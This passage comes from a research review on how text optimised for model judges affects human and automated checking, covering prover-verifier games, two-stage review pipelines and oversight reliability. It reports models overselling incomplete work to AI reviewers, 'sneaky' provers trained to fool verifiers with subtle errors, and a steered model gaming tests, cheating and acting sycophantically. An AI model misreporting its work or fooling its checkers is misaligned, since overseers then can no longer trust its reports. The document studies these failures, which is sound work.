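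According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard the reward models' limited information as a realistic part of the design. Some machine readers do have limited information, such as the model judges that reward citations they can't open. The human results still show that a writer can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its grader can't tell which answer is right, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when writer and grader both have the information they need.

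Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something similar in newer models, based on first-hand experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks. The models often oversold incomplete work, and their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that they had achieved something they hadn't. Runs in which the models cheated tended to accomplish less but look better. The author suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded this behaviour. The account includes no controlled measurements, the models are no longer current, and the author thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be much reduced within a year.

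### Training a strong model to satisfy a weak checker

The strongest evidence that optimising text for a machine reader can help people comes from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school maths problems, rewarding only the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking those from a less heavily trained model.

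The reward depended only on the answer, so the solutions could become unreadable even though no grader favoured unreadable text. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that model judges caught fewer errors after preference optimisation, another kind of training.

Kirchner and colleagues then added a second model to the training. The large model, called the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, called the verifier, scored how likely each one was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

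Each round begins with the verifier. The researchers know the right answers, so they can train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then train the prover on a separate set of problems. In half of its attempts, a prompt tells it to be helpful, and in the other half to be "sneaky", which means writing a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. If *V′* is the verifier's score minus the average for that batch of solutions, the prover's reward is

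$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer doesn't suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prover is supposed to answer correctly in the helpful role and incorrectly in the sneaky role. In the helpful role, it gets the highest reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as unusually convincing, and it loses points for convincing wrong ones. A solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing gets −1 in either role.

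Both models return to their original weights for the next round, but the verifier's training data now includes solutions from earlier provers. A trick that fooled the last verifier is therefore less likely to fool the next, and in later rounds the sneaky prover needed more training to find one that worked.

Its errors also became less obvious. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly wrote that his age was 5 × 9 but gave the result as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and carried the mistake through to an answer of 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is consistent, so a reader has to compare the solution with the question to find the error.

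For the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the helpful prover or the comparison models. After the analysis excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance, nearly 16,000 judgments remained, on a mix of right and wrong solutions. People became faster and more accurate as the rounds progressed. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

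This improvement came with a smaller gain in accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as training for right answers alone produced. They suggest that the tax might be lower if one model solved the problem and another wrote the explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) develops this approach.

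In another version, the prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool over successive rounds, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human test was a pilot with 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. Still, the successful version rewarded correct answers as well as convincing ones, and training on the verifier's score alone might not have helped people judge solutions.

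The verifier's size mattered too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense, possibly because so weak a verifier couldn't check the work at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because so strong a verifier can accept solutions that a person can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the training separately for each size, so better settings might have improved either result.

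The experiment covered one kind of problem, and the researchers could always tell whether an answer was right. An essay or a medical recommendation has no answer key that developers could use to penalize a convincing mistake.

### Papers rewritten to raise a predicted score

People may also like text that a model has revised to raise a machine's score. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites research papers to increase the citations a model predicts for them. It uses a rubric, a list of criteria on which a model scores each paper.

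To find the rubric, one model proposed criteria and another scored papers on them. A regression then used the scores to predict how often other researchers would cite each paper within a year. The system repeatedly revised the criteria that predicted best. The data covered 26,707 papers from two large machine-learning conferences. The papers averaged about two citations each, counting only those that engage substantially with the paper. The best rubric's predictions were off by about 1.9 citations on average, compared with nearly 5 for predictions based on human reviewers' scores.

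A rewriting model then edited each paper to raise its score on this rubric. It proposed replacements for particular passages, and the software blocked changes to tables. A model scored the paper again after each revision, and the search continued from the best version so far, for up to 120 steps. Borderline papers gained about three points, whether the rewriting model was OpenAI's o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

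The human test used 364 pairs of papers, each an original and its revision. Three researchers or engineers, who had or were completing a relevant doctorate, chose the better paper in each pair without knowing which one the system had revised. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79%. All three preferred the revision in 174 pairs and the original in 12. The revisions received about 74% of individual votes.

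This is good evidence that optimising for a model's score need not produce papers that experts dislike. It fits Miletić and Falk's finding that researchers preferred model-edited passages, and *APRES* used larger samples and more extensive revisions. But the people in *APRES* compared each revision only with the original. The system raised the predicted score of borderline papers by 3.33 points with the special rubric and by 1.24 without it. People didn't see the simpler revisions made without the rubric, and might have liked them just as much.

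The readers also judged quality and didn't look for planted errors. *APRES* acknowledges that the rewriting model could have changed a technical description or introduced a subtle mistake despite its instructions. A clearer paper is easier to check if its claims are unchanged, but more persuasive writing could help a weak paper pass review.

### Behaviour towards an automated grader

A model trained with many graders might also learn to behave differently depending on who seems likely to read its answer. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) tests this in Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a script or a person would evaluate the answer. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two versions, then added that average to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model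 worked on other tasks.

When pushed strongly towards a human grader, the model more often wrote warm, conversational prose about a maths problem and failed to put its answer in the required format, or gave no definite answer at all. Moderate pushes had no significant effect on its success at programming tasks.

The model's behaviour also changed. When the researchers gave it a task with a flawed grading rule, pushing it towards a human grader made it more willing to give a good answer that would score badly under the rule. Pushing it towards an automated grader lowered its accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions. In some cases, it identified the right answer in its reasoning trace but then chose the misconception because the question looked like a trivia test. The push towards an automated grader also made it more likely to cause a person's death in a simulated scenario,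 which is hard to explain as an attempt to get a higher score from a grading script.

Expecting a human grader improved some behaviour, but it also made the model more sycophantic and made it cheat more on one set of impossible programming tasks. In a text adventure, a push towards an automated grader made the model more violent but less deceptive. The researchers are less confident in the sycophancy and programming results, which came from early attempts.

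The prompts also changed what was graded, since the script checked whether an answer was correct while the person evaluated it more generally. A reply to the post used new prompts to separate this difference from the grader's identity, and found that each accounted for a large part of the original effect on activations. In milder tests, the distinction between a machine and a person affected how far the model exploited a flawed grading rule but had no effect on the simulated killing, while the distinction between correctness and general quality affected the killing but had little effect on the exploitation. In stronger tests, even a random change to the activations affected the killing, so those results are hard to interpret.

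Altering a model's activations may also produce behaviour that no ordinary prompt would. The researchers report that early experiments with prompts alone suggest a similar effect, but they haven't yet tested larger models. They also didn't compare a script with a model judge, which reads prose and can respond to its presentation. The experiment therefore suggests that the expected grader can change what a model writes, but it doesn't show that models write differently for a model judge than for a person.

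## What happens when a model and a person check the same output in turn

In two-stage checking, a model judge screens outputs and a person then reviews those that pass. An error survives only if both miss it, so a format that makes people worse at finding errors can still be the better choice if it helps the model enough.

Suppose the model misses a share *a* of the errors and the person misses a share *b*. If their misses are independent and every error that either finds is corrected, a share *a* × *b* remains. The table applies this to 100 errors in three imaginary pipelines.

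| Version | Model misses | Person misses | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 30% | 12 |
| Dense text | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| Dense text, better model | 20% | 50% | 10 |

With the ordinary model, plain text is safer, because the model's gain from dense text doesn't make up for the person's loss. With the better model, dense text is safer. In general, dense text wins when

$$a_{\text{dense}}\, b_{\text{dense}} < a_{\text{plain}}\, b_{\text{plain}} \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \frac{a_{\text{dense}}}{a_{\text{plain}}} < \frac{b_{\text{plain}}}{b_{\text{dense}}}$$

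Here the person's miss rate rises from 30% to 50%, so the model's has to fall to less than three fifths of what it was, from 40% to below 24%. (The trade-off disappears if each checker can read its own version.)

This calculation doesn't include preference rates. A model judge that always picks the dense version may miss just as many errors in it as in the plain one, in which case the dense version only makes the person's job harder. The calculation also leaves out right answers that a checker rejects by mistake. If the model and the person each wrongly reject 10% of the right answers they see, the pipeline loses 19% of the right answers.

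### Errors that both checkers miss

A person is probably worse at catching errors the model has missed than errors it has caught, so the two checks are unlikely to be independent. The errors that pass the model tend to be the best disguised, and a plausible invented figure may get past both for the same reason. The number of errors that survive both checks depends on the person's miss rate on errors the model missed, which can be much higher than their overall miss rate.

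Code review provides some direct evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the faulty change became part of the project and missed the other half, which were found later. The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed.

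Suppose people miss 30 of every 100 bugs. If the AI reviewer missed those 30 at the rate measured on bugs that people caught, it would miss about 6. At the rate measured on bugs that people missed, it misses about 11. The comparison isn't perfect, because the half that people caught came from review comments and the half they missed came from later bug reports, so the two may differ in kind. Neither half includes bugs that nobody has found.

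People and models also don't all miss the same bugs. According to its own project page, Sashiko, an AI system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel, found 53.6% of the bugs in 1,000 changes that had all passed human review. Human reviewers missed every bug in this sample by design, so the result can't support the page's suggestion that Sashiko is already better than they are. A fair comparison would also need to include the bugs that people catch and Sashiko misses.

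Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and model mistakes on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. The most common answer among three people was wrong on 37.5% of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%. If the mistakes were independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

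The correlation between human and model mistakes was 0.41. Between Sonnet and a Gemini model it was 0.60, so a person makes a more independent second checker than another model does. With a correlation of φ, the share of errors that survive two-stage checking becomes

$$ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With φ at 0.41, 21 errors survive instead of 12 in plain text, 24 instead of 15 in dense text, and 18 instead of 10 in dense text with the better model. The ranking of the three pipelines stays the same. But in plain text the person now misses 53% of the errors that reach them, although their overall miss rate is still 30%.

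A pipeline that handles only one kind of output may have a lower correlation than this, because Shi and colleagues' questions vary widely in difficulty, and people and models both fail on the hard ones. Presentation could also change the correlation. Citations that don't support an answer seem to sway both people and model judges, so adding citations could make them miss the same errors more often, even if neither misses more errors in total.

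Agreement between the two checkers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plain-text answers are wrong and neither checker ever rejects a right one. After the model screens them, 40 wrong answers remain among 940, or 4.3%. If the person also approves an answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to 1.3% when the two checkers' misses are independent, but only to 2.3% when their misses have a correlation of 0.41. If the person approves whatever the model has passed, the chance stays at 4.3%.

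Agreement is even more misleading as a guide to how many errors remain. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times, and the same method works for errors if both checkers read every output. If the model finds 60 errors, the person finds 70, and 42 are on both lists, the estimate is 60 × 70 / 42, or 100 errors. With the correlated misses, about 51 errors are on both lists and the estimate drops to 82. The checkers have found 79 errors between them, so only three seem to remain, but 21 do.

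### How a model's help changes the person's judgement

Shi and colleagues also had people answer the questions with a model's help. One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. For another group, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers for people to edit. Overall accuracy hardly changed: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

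These averages combine two opposite changes. On questions that Sonnet got right on its own, human accuracy rose by 7.3 points with its help. On questions that it got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's help, human accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right and fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. As a result, people and Sonnet were both wrong on about 28% of the questions instead of 22%. Shi and colleagues caution that differences between these groups don't establish what the help itself caused.

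Offering alternatives didn't prevent the problem. In some of the lie-detection questions, Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Only 11% of the people who chose from the list in these cases chose the right answer, even though the screen didn't show which candidate was Sonnet's top one. Perhaps the rationale for the wrong answer was the most convincing.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had little confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Their accuracy had little room to fall, since they got fewer than a third of the questions right without help.

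### What helped in Google DeepMind's experiments

The most detailed tests of what to show a reviewer come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. High-quality human raters had labeled the 1,918 sentences in the test set. An AI rater judged the same sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about them. It ran 50 times per sentence and gave the most common verdict, with the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

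The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

Jain and colleagues then showed different parts of the AI rater's work to different groups, which averaged 72 people each. The table gives individual accuracy on those 280 sentences.

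| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Reliably lower than without help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Reliably lower than without help |

Showing search results and quotations raised overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only reliable gain from any version. The fuller versions helped most when the AI was right, but they also misled people when it was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since a person can check a claim against a quotation but can only believe or disbelieve a verdict.

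A verdict by itself did not reliably mislead people, but they over-relied on it when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing cases, one for each verdict, which neither misled nor helped them. This version had twice as much text as the next longest, and many people may have ignored it.

In a later round with people from the same pool, quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and showing the reasoning, verdicts and confidence together now lowered overall accuracy. The reviewers had become more practised by then, and their individual accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Help that works for new reviewers may therefore make no difference, or even lower their accuracy, a few months later.

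In two-stage checking, the person knows that every output they receive has passed the model's check, even if the model's verdict is hidden. Screening also reduces the share of wrong answers they see, from 10% to 4.3% in the plain-text example, and someone who rarely finds an error may stop looking carefully.

### Sending people the cases the model is unsure about

Jain and colleagues combined the AI and human ratings without two-stage checking. They accepted the AI rater's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also had the search results and quotations.

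Some of the last gain may come from practice. The 89.3% figure is based on human ratings from the first round, whereas the people given quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, practised people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

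The main weakness of this arrangement is that people never see the AI rater's confident mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that the rater made about 236 mistakes on the whole set, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. No human reviewer could have caught the other 125. If a writer learns to produce text that makes a model judge confident, more of the judge's mistakes will go unreviewed.

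The method also needs a model that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. On a broader set of tasks, Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by combining human and model answers, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar in both cases. The potential gain was small anyway, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and answer source. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better checker alone.

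### Having a second model audit the first

Another model costs less than a person, so developers may want one to check the judge's work. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a second model, the auditor, read a judge's reasoning and answer before giving the final verdict. They compared auditors using Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, as the judge. The main questions were multiple-choice, with a misleading cue added. The cue was a claim that most respondents favoured one option, a claim that experts did, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion. On its own, Qwen answered 77.6% of these questions correctly.

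The table averages the results over the four kinds of cue.

| Second model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after reading Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate of the five models when it answered alone but the least accurate as an auditor, so a developer who chose an auditor by its own resistance to bias would have picked the worst one. When the cue was a claim about what most people chose, reading Qwen's reasoning cut Kimi's accuracy from 87.5% to 40.0%, less than half of Qwen's accuracy without an audit. Much as in Jain and colleagues' experiments with people, seeing another checker's reasoning could make a good checker worse.

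The best auditor also depended on the cue. GPT-4o did best on three of the four cues, but GLM-5 did far better when the cue was the user's opinion. Wang and colleagues used half the questions to choose an auditor for each kind of cue and the other half to test the choice. Accuracy was 88.4% with the chosen auditors, 82.4% with GPT-4o auditing every question, and 80.5% with no audit. The whole gain over GPT-4o came from the user-opinion questions, where switching to GLM-5 raised accuracy from 63% to 87%.

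Developers can use this method only if they know which bias each question contains, and they rarely would. Replacing Qwen with Kimi-K2.5 would have worked about as well as the best combination of auditors, and would have required one verdict instead of two. Wang and colleagues assume that the first judge has to stay for some other reason, such as price or a contract. They didn't try having the auditor commit to its own answer before reading Qwen's, and none of their cues involved length, layout or jargon.

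### Guarantees when the reviewer makes mistakes

These experiments report average accuracy, which does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what a person who sometimes makes mistakes can guarantee by questioning a model about a claim, even if the model is trying to deceive them.

Their example is a conference organiser who receives a schedule from a model, along with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule breaks even one of 100 requirements, each random check has at least a 1% chance of picking a broken one, whatever the model writes.

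The analysis needs three numbers for each check. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, which is 0.99 here. The person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. When the claim is true, the model supplies an adequate answer with probability at least *g*. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person performs incorrectly, so its overall chance of passing is at most

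$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by *q̄* after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. They reject it as soon as a check fails or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*. If acceptance takes *K* checks and there is time for all of them, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (*gc*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

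The proof requires the limits on *q*, *c* and *g* to hold at every point in the conversation, whatever has happened before, but it doesn't require mistakes in different checks to be independent. The limit on *c* has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes the comparison harder. The experiments on human error-finding measure only a reviewer's average success rate, which can't establish such a limit.

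Guarantees can also require many checks. For the schedule, with *c* at 0.9 and *δ* at 5%, each passed check raises the score by only about 0.9%, so the organiser needs 332 passes. Even a perfect checker would need 299. Over 332 checks, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim falls to 0.9<sup>332</sup>, which is practically zero.

The method works much better when each check is powerful. To check a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91.1% of the time. The corresponding figures for doing the whole multiplication with the same effort are 6.2% and 93.8%, so it misses their 5% target for false acceptance.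 But these figures depend on their assumptions about how reliable people are at each task. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as they assumed, it would also meet both targets.

Nobody has tested the protocol on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model questioned another, without the formal checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct initial answers without any change, and only 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. If a checker can't follow the subject, its approval doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, however long the questioning lasts.

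### Automated code review at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in a typical change more than doubled in a year, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes, mostly because of AI agents. Human reviewers couldn't keep up, so Meta introduced RADAR, which uses models to screen changes. It approves the low-risk ones, and people review the changes that don't pass the screen rather than those that do.

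RADAR first checks who or what wrote a change, and excludes sensitive code. A statistical model then scores the risk that the change will cause a failure in a live product. For code written by people, only the safest 5% of changes qualify by default, while changes by AI programs with a good record can qualify if they are in the safer half. A language model then reads the code. To pass, every edit must fit a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem disqualifies the change. Changes that pass then go through automatic validation.

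By the time of the report, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Its approval rate reached 60.31% after Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Developers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused failures in production one-fiftieth as often.

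Those last two figures mostly can't be credited to the review, because RADAR handles the changes that were safest to begin with. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause failures. The unflagged changes would cause failures about one-thirteenth as often as the flagged ones, even if nobody reviewed either group. To measure the review's effect, Meta would have to send a random sample of qualifying changes to people as well.

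RADAR also changes the two-stage calculation, because AI-written changes that pass every stage can go into use without human review. With no person checking these changes, a share *a* of their errors survives screening, instead of *a* × *b*, until tests or monitoring catch them. The arrangement makes sense if the changes are simple enough for *a* to be very small and if mistakes are easy to undo. It would be a poor fit for medical advice, because restoring an earlier version would not undo the harm.

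*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a code change and another approves it. It recommends adding different kinds of evidence as the risk rises, including automatic analysis of the code, tests, security checks, review by the team responsible, and a trial release to a few users. Such evidence helps when models and people prefer opposite presentations, because a test that runs the code isn't affected by a confident comment or an elaborate layout. But weak tests can miss the same errors that a reader misses, as the students' tests did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

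### Measurements for a working pipeline

An organisation that uses two-stage checking can measure most of what the calculation needs. The most useful figure is how often its reviewers catch errors that the model judge has passed. The organisation can collect outputs that it knows to be wrong, run them through the judge, and mix the ones that pass into the reviewers' ordinary work. About 100 of these are enough to estimate the reviewers' miss rate to within 10 percentage points. If the judge misses 30% of errors, getting 100 takes about 330 wrong outputs. Real model mistakes work better for this than planted ones. The organisation also needs to track how many right outputs the reviewers reject, in case they are only growing more suspicious.

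Reviewers should also see a random sample of what the model rejects. Otherwise, nobody will notice if it throws out good answers because they are short or plain. If reviewers don't know which outputs belong to this sample, they also can't assume that the model approved everything they receive. The sample has to be large enough for them to take seriously the possibility that the model rejected a given output.

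With both samples, the organisation can record disagreements by format, logging each output's length, layout, number of citations and amount of jargon next to the two verdicts and, where possible, whether the output was correct. Format varies with content in these records, so the organisation can more safely compare formats by showing some outputs in a randomly chosen format and counting how many errors get past both checks in each. That count includes any overlap between the checkers' misses, so the organisation doesn't have to assume that they miss errors independently.

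The calculation also assumes that somebody corrects every error that a checker finds. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are three different outcomes. It mentions that developers at the company Beko resolved 73.8% of the comments from an automated reviewer. That figure doesn't show how many faults they repaired. A pipeline that counts closed comments as corrected errors will overestimate how effective both its checkers are.

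All these measurements go out of date when the judge changes. In Yang and colleagues' test, the share of bugs that the leading Claude model caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. An improvement that large can reverse a decision about format. In the imaginary pipelines, dense text is the worse choice when the model misses 30% of errors but the better one when it misses 20%.

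## Giving the machine and the person separate versions

The calculation for two-stage checking assumed that the model and the person read the same text. Suppose instead that the model reads dense text, the person reads plain text, and each misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 9 of 100 errors remain, compared with 12 when both read plain text and 15 when both read dense text. If their misses are as correlated as the human and model mistakes that Shi and colleagues measured, about 18 remain, compared with 21 when both read plain text.

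This gain is modest, and it depends on both versions making the same claims. If rewriting a dense report in plain language introduces new errors, only the person can catch them, because the model never reads the plain version. Ten new errors would leave three more undetected, bringing the total back to 12. Omissions matter too if the dense version is the one people will use, as with a program and its plain-language summary. An error that the summary leaves out has a 30% chance of surviving instead of 9%, so leaving out 14 of the 100 errors would also cancel the gain.

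### A translator that keeps the solver's answer

Kirchner and colleagues' model lost some accuracy in making its solutions easy to check, a loss called the legibility tax. To avoid it, Kim and Lee split the job between a solver and a translator. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the finished solution so that a weaker model, the verifier, can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's final answer even when that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee argue that checkability shouldn't be defined to require correctness, because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

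Training is a game with three players. A faithful translator gets a higher reward when the verifier rates its version of the solver's answer as convincing. A sneaky translator gets a higher reward when the verifier rates a wrong answer as convincing, and it is given the right answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier gets a higher reward for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium only if three conditions hold:

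- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier gives *v* = 1 to every translation with a right answer.
- The verifier gives *v* = 0 to every solution with a wrong answer, including ones that nobody has written yet.

The last condition holds because the verifier commits to its scores before the translators respond. If any wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky translator would use it and the verifier would lose points, so the best verifier scores every wrong solution at zero or below.

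The theorem doesn't guarantee a readable translation, though it seems to. A verifier that solved every problem itself and checked only the final answer would meet the theorem's conditions even if the translation were unreadable. The pressure to write clearly comes from the verifier being too weak to solve every problem itself, which the theorem doesn't model.

Kim and Lee tested the method on school maths with two small, old models. Llama 2 7B was the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model was the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

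| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and be checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. This high rate is to be expected, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it.

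The comparison with joint training is also uncertain. The single model had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the translator started from the solver's finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. They also stopped the joint training in its fourth round, when the sneaky version could no longer catch up, but ran their own method for eight rounds.

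Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people, and one of their examples suggests they should. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver works out that 3 × 42 is 126 and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126, then states that the answer is 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and states that the answer is 126. Kim and Lee praise the faithful version for getting straight to the point, but a reader has to supply the missing step to see which answer is right. By their definition the translation is still faithful, because it only has to keep the same final answer.

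The verifier in this game reads the same translation a person would read, so people don't have to approve a text that no machine has checked. However, the verifier doesn't get a separate version.

### Records for agents and pages for people

Another approach keeps the human version unchanged and adds one for machines. *Knows* (Yu and Wang, 2026) attaches a structured file to a research paper. The file lists the paper's claims, assumptions and limitations, the evidence for each, and the relations between them, with pointers to places in the PDF. An AI agent can read the file first and open the paper only if it needs more.

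To test the format, Yu and Wang asked six models 140 questions about 20 well-known papers from 14 disciplines. Each model answered once from the full paper and once from the record alone.

| Model | Right from the paper | Right from the record | Reduction in text read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19% | 47% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25% | 67% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54% | 54% | 63% |
| MiMO-V2-Flash | 76% | 66% | 69% |
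| Kimi-K2.5 | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| MiMO-V2-Pro | 85% | 71% | 86% |

The two smallest models gained a great deal, mostly because they handled long papers poorly. On papers of more than 20,000 words, they averaged 7% when given the paper and 64% when given the record. On papers under 2,000 words, the record added only eight points. Of the four larger models, one gained, two lost and one stayed the same, so for a capable model the main benefit is lower cost. In a smaller test, agents could turn to the paper when the record seemed insufficient, and five of the six models did best with this arrangement.

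These results don't show that machines need a special format. When Yu and Wang removed the relations between claims, the most distinctive part of the structure, accuracy fell by only one point. A list of claims alone kept 88% of the full record's accuracy. A short summary in ordinary prose might have worked just as well, but Yu and Wang compared the record only with the full paper. Claude Opus wrote both the records and the questions, which probably favoured the records. Answering questions about a paper is also a different task from finding its mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a model judge would catch more errors in a record.

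Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose something similar for websites. Browsers already send servers a list of the formats they accept. An agent would also identify itself and request a format designed for agents, while browsers would still request ordinary pages. The publisher would keep one store of content, and the server would produce the right version for each visitor. The change would come in three phases: ordinary pages only, then both formats side by side, then the agent format as the main one, with ordinary pages kept for older browsers.

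This is a design, not an experiment, so it provides no evidence that agents would make fewer mistakes. It also relies on publishers to keep the two versions the same. A shop could show people one refund policy and agents another, and a person who relied on an agent might never see the difference.

### A proof for the checker and an explanation for people

The separation is most complete in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program called a kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its style.

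The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, now has a proof of this kind. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

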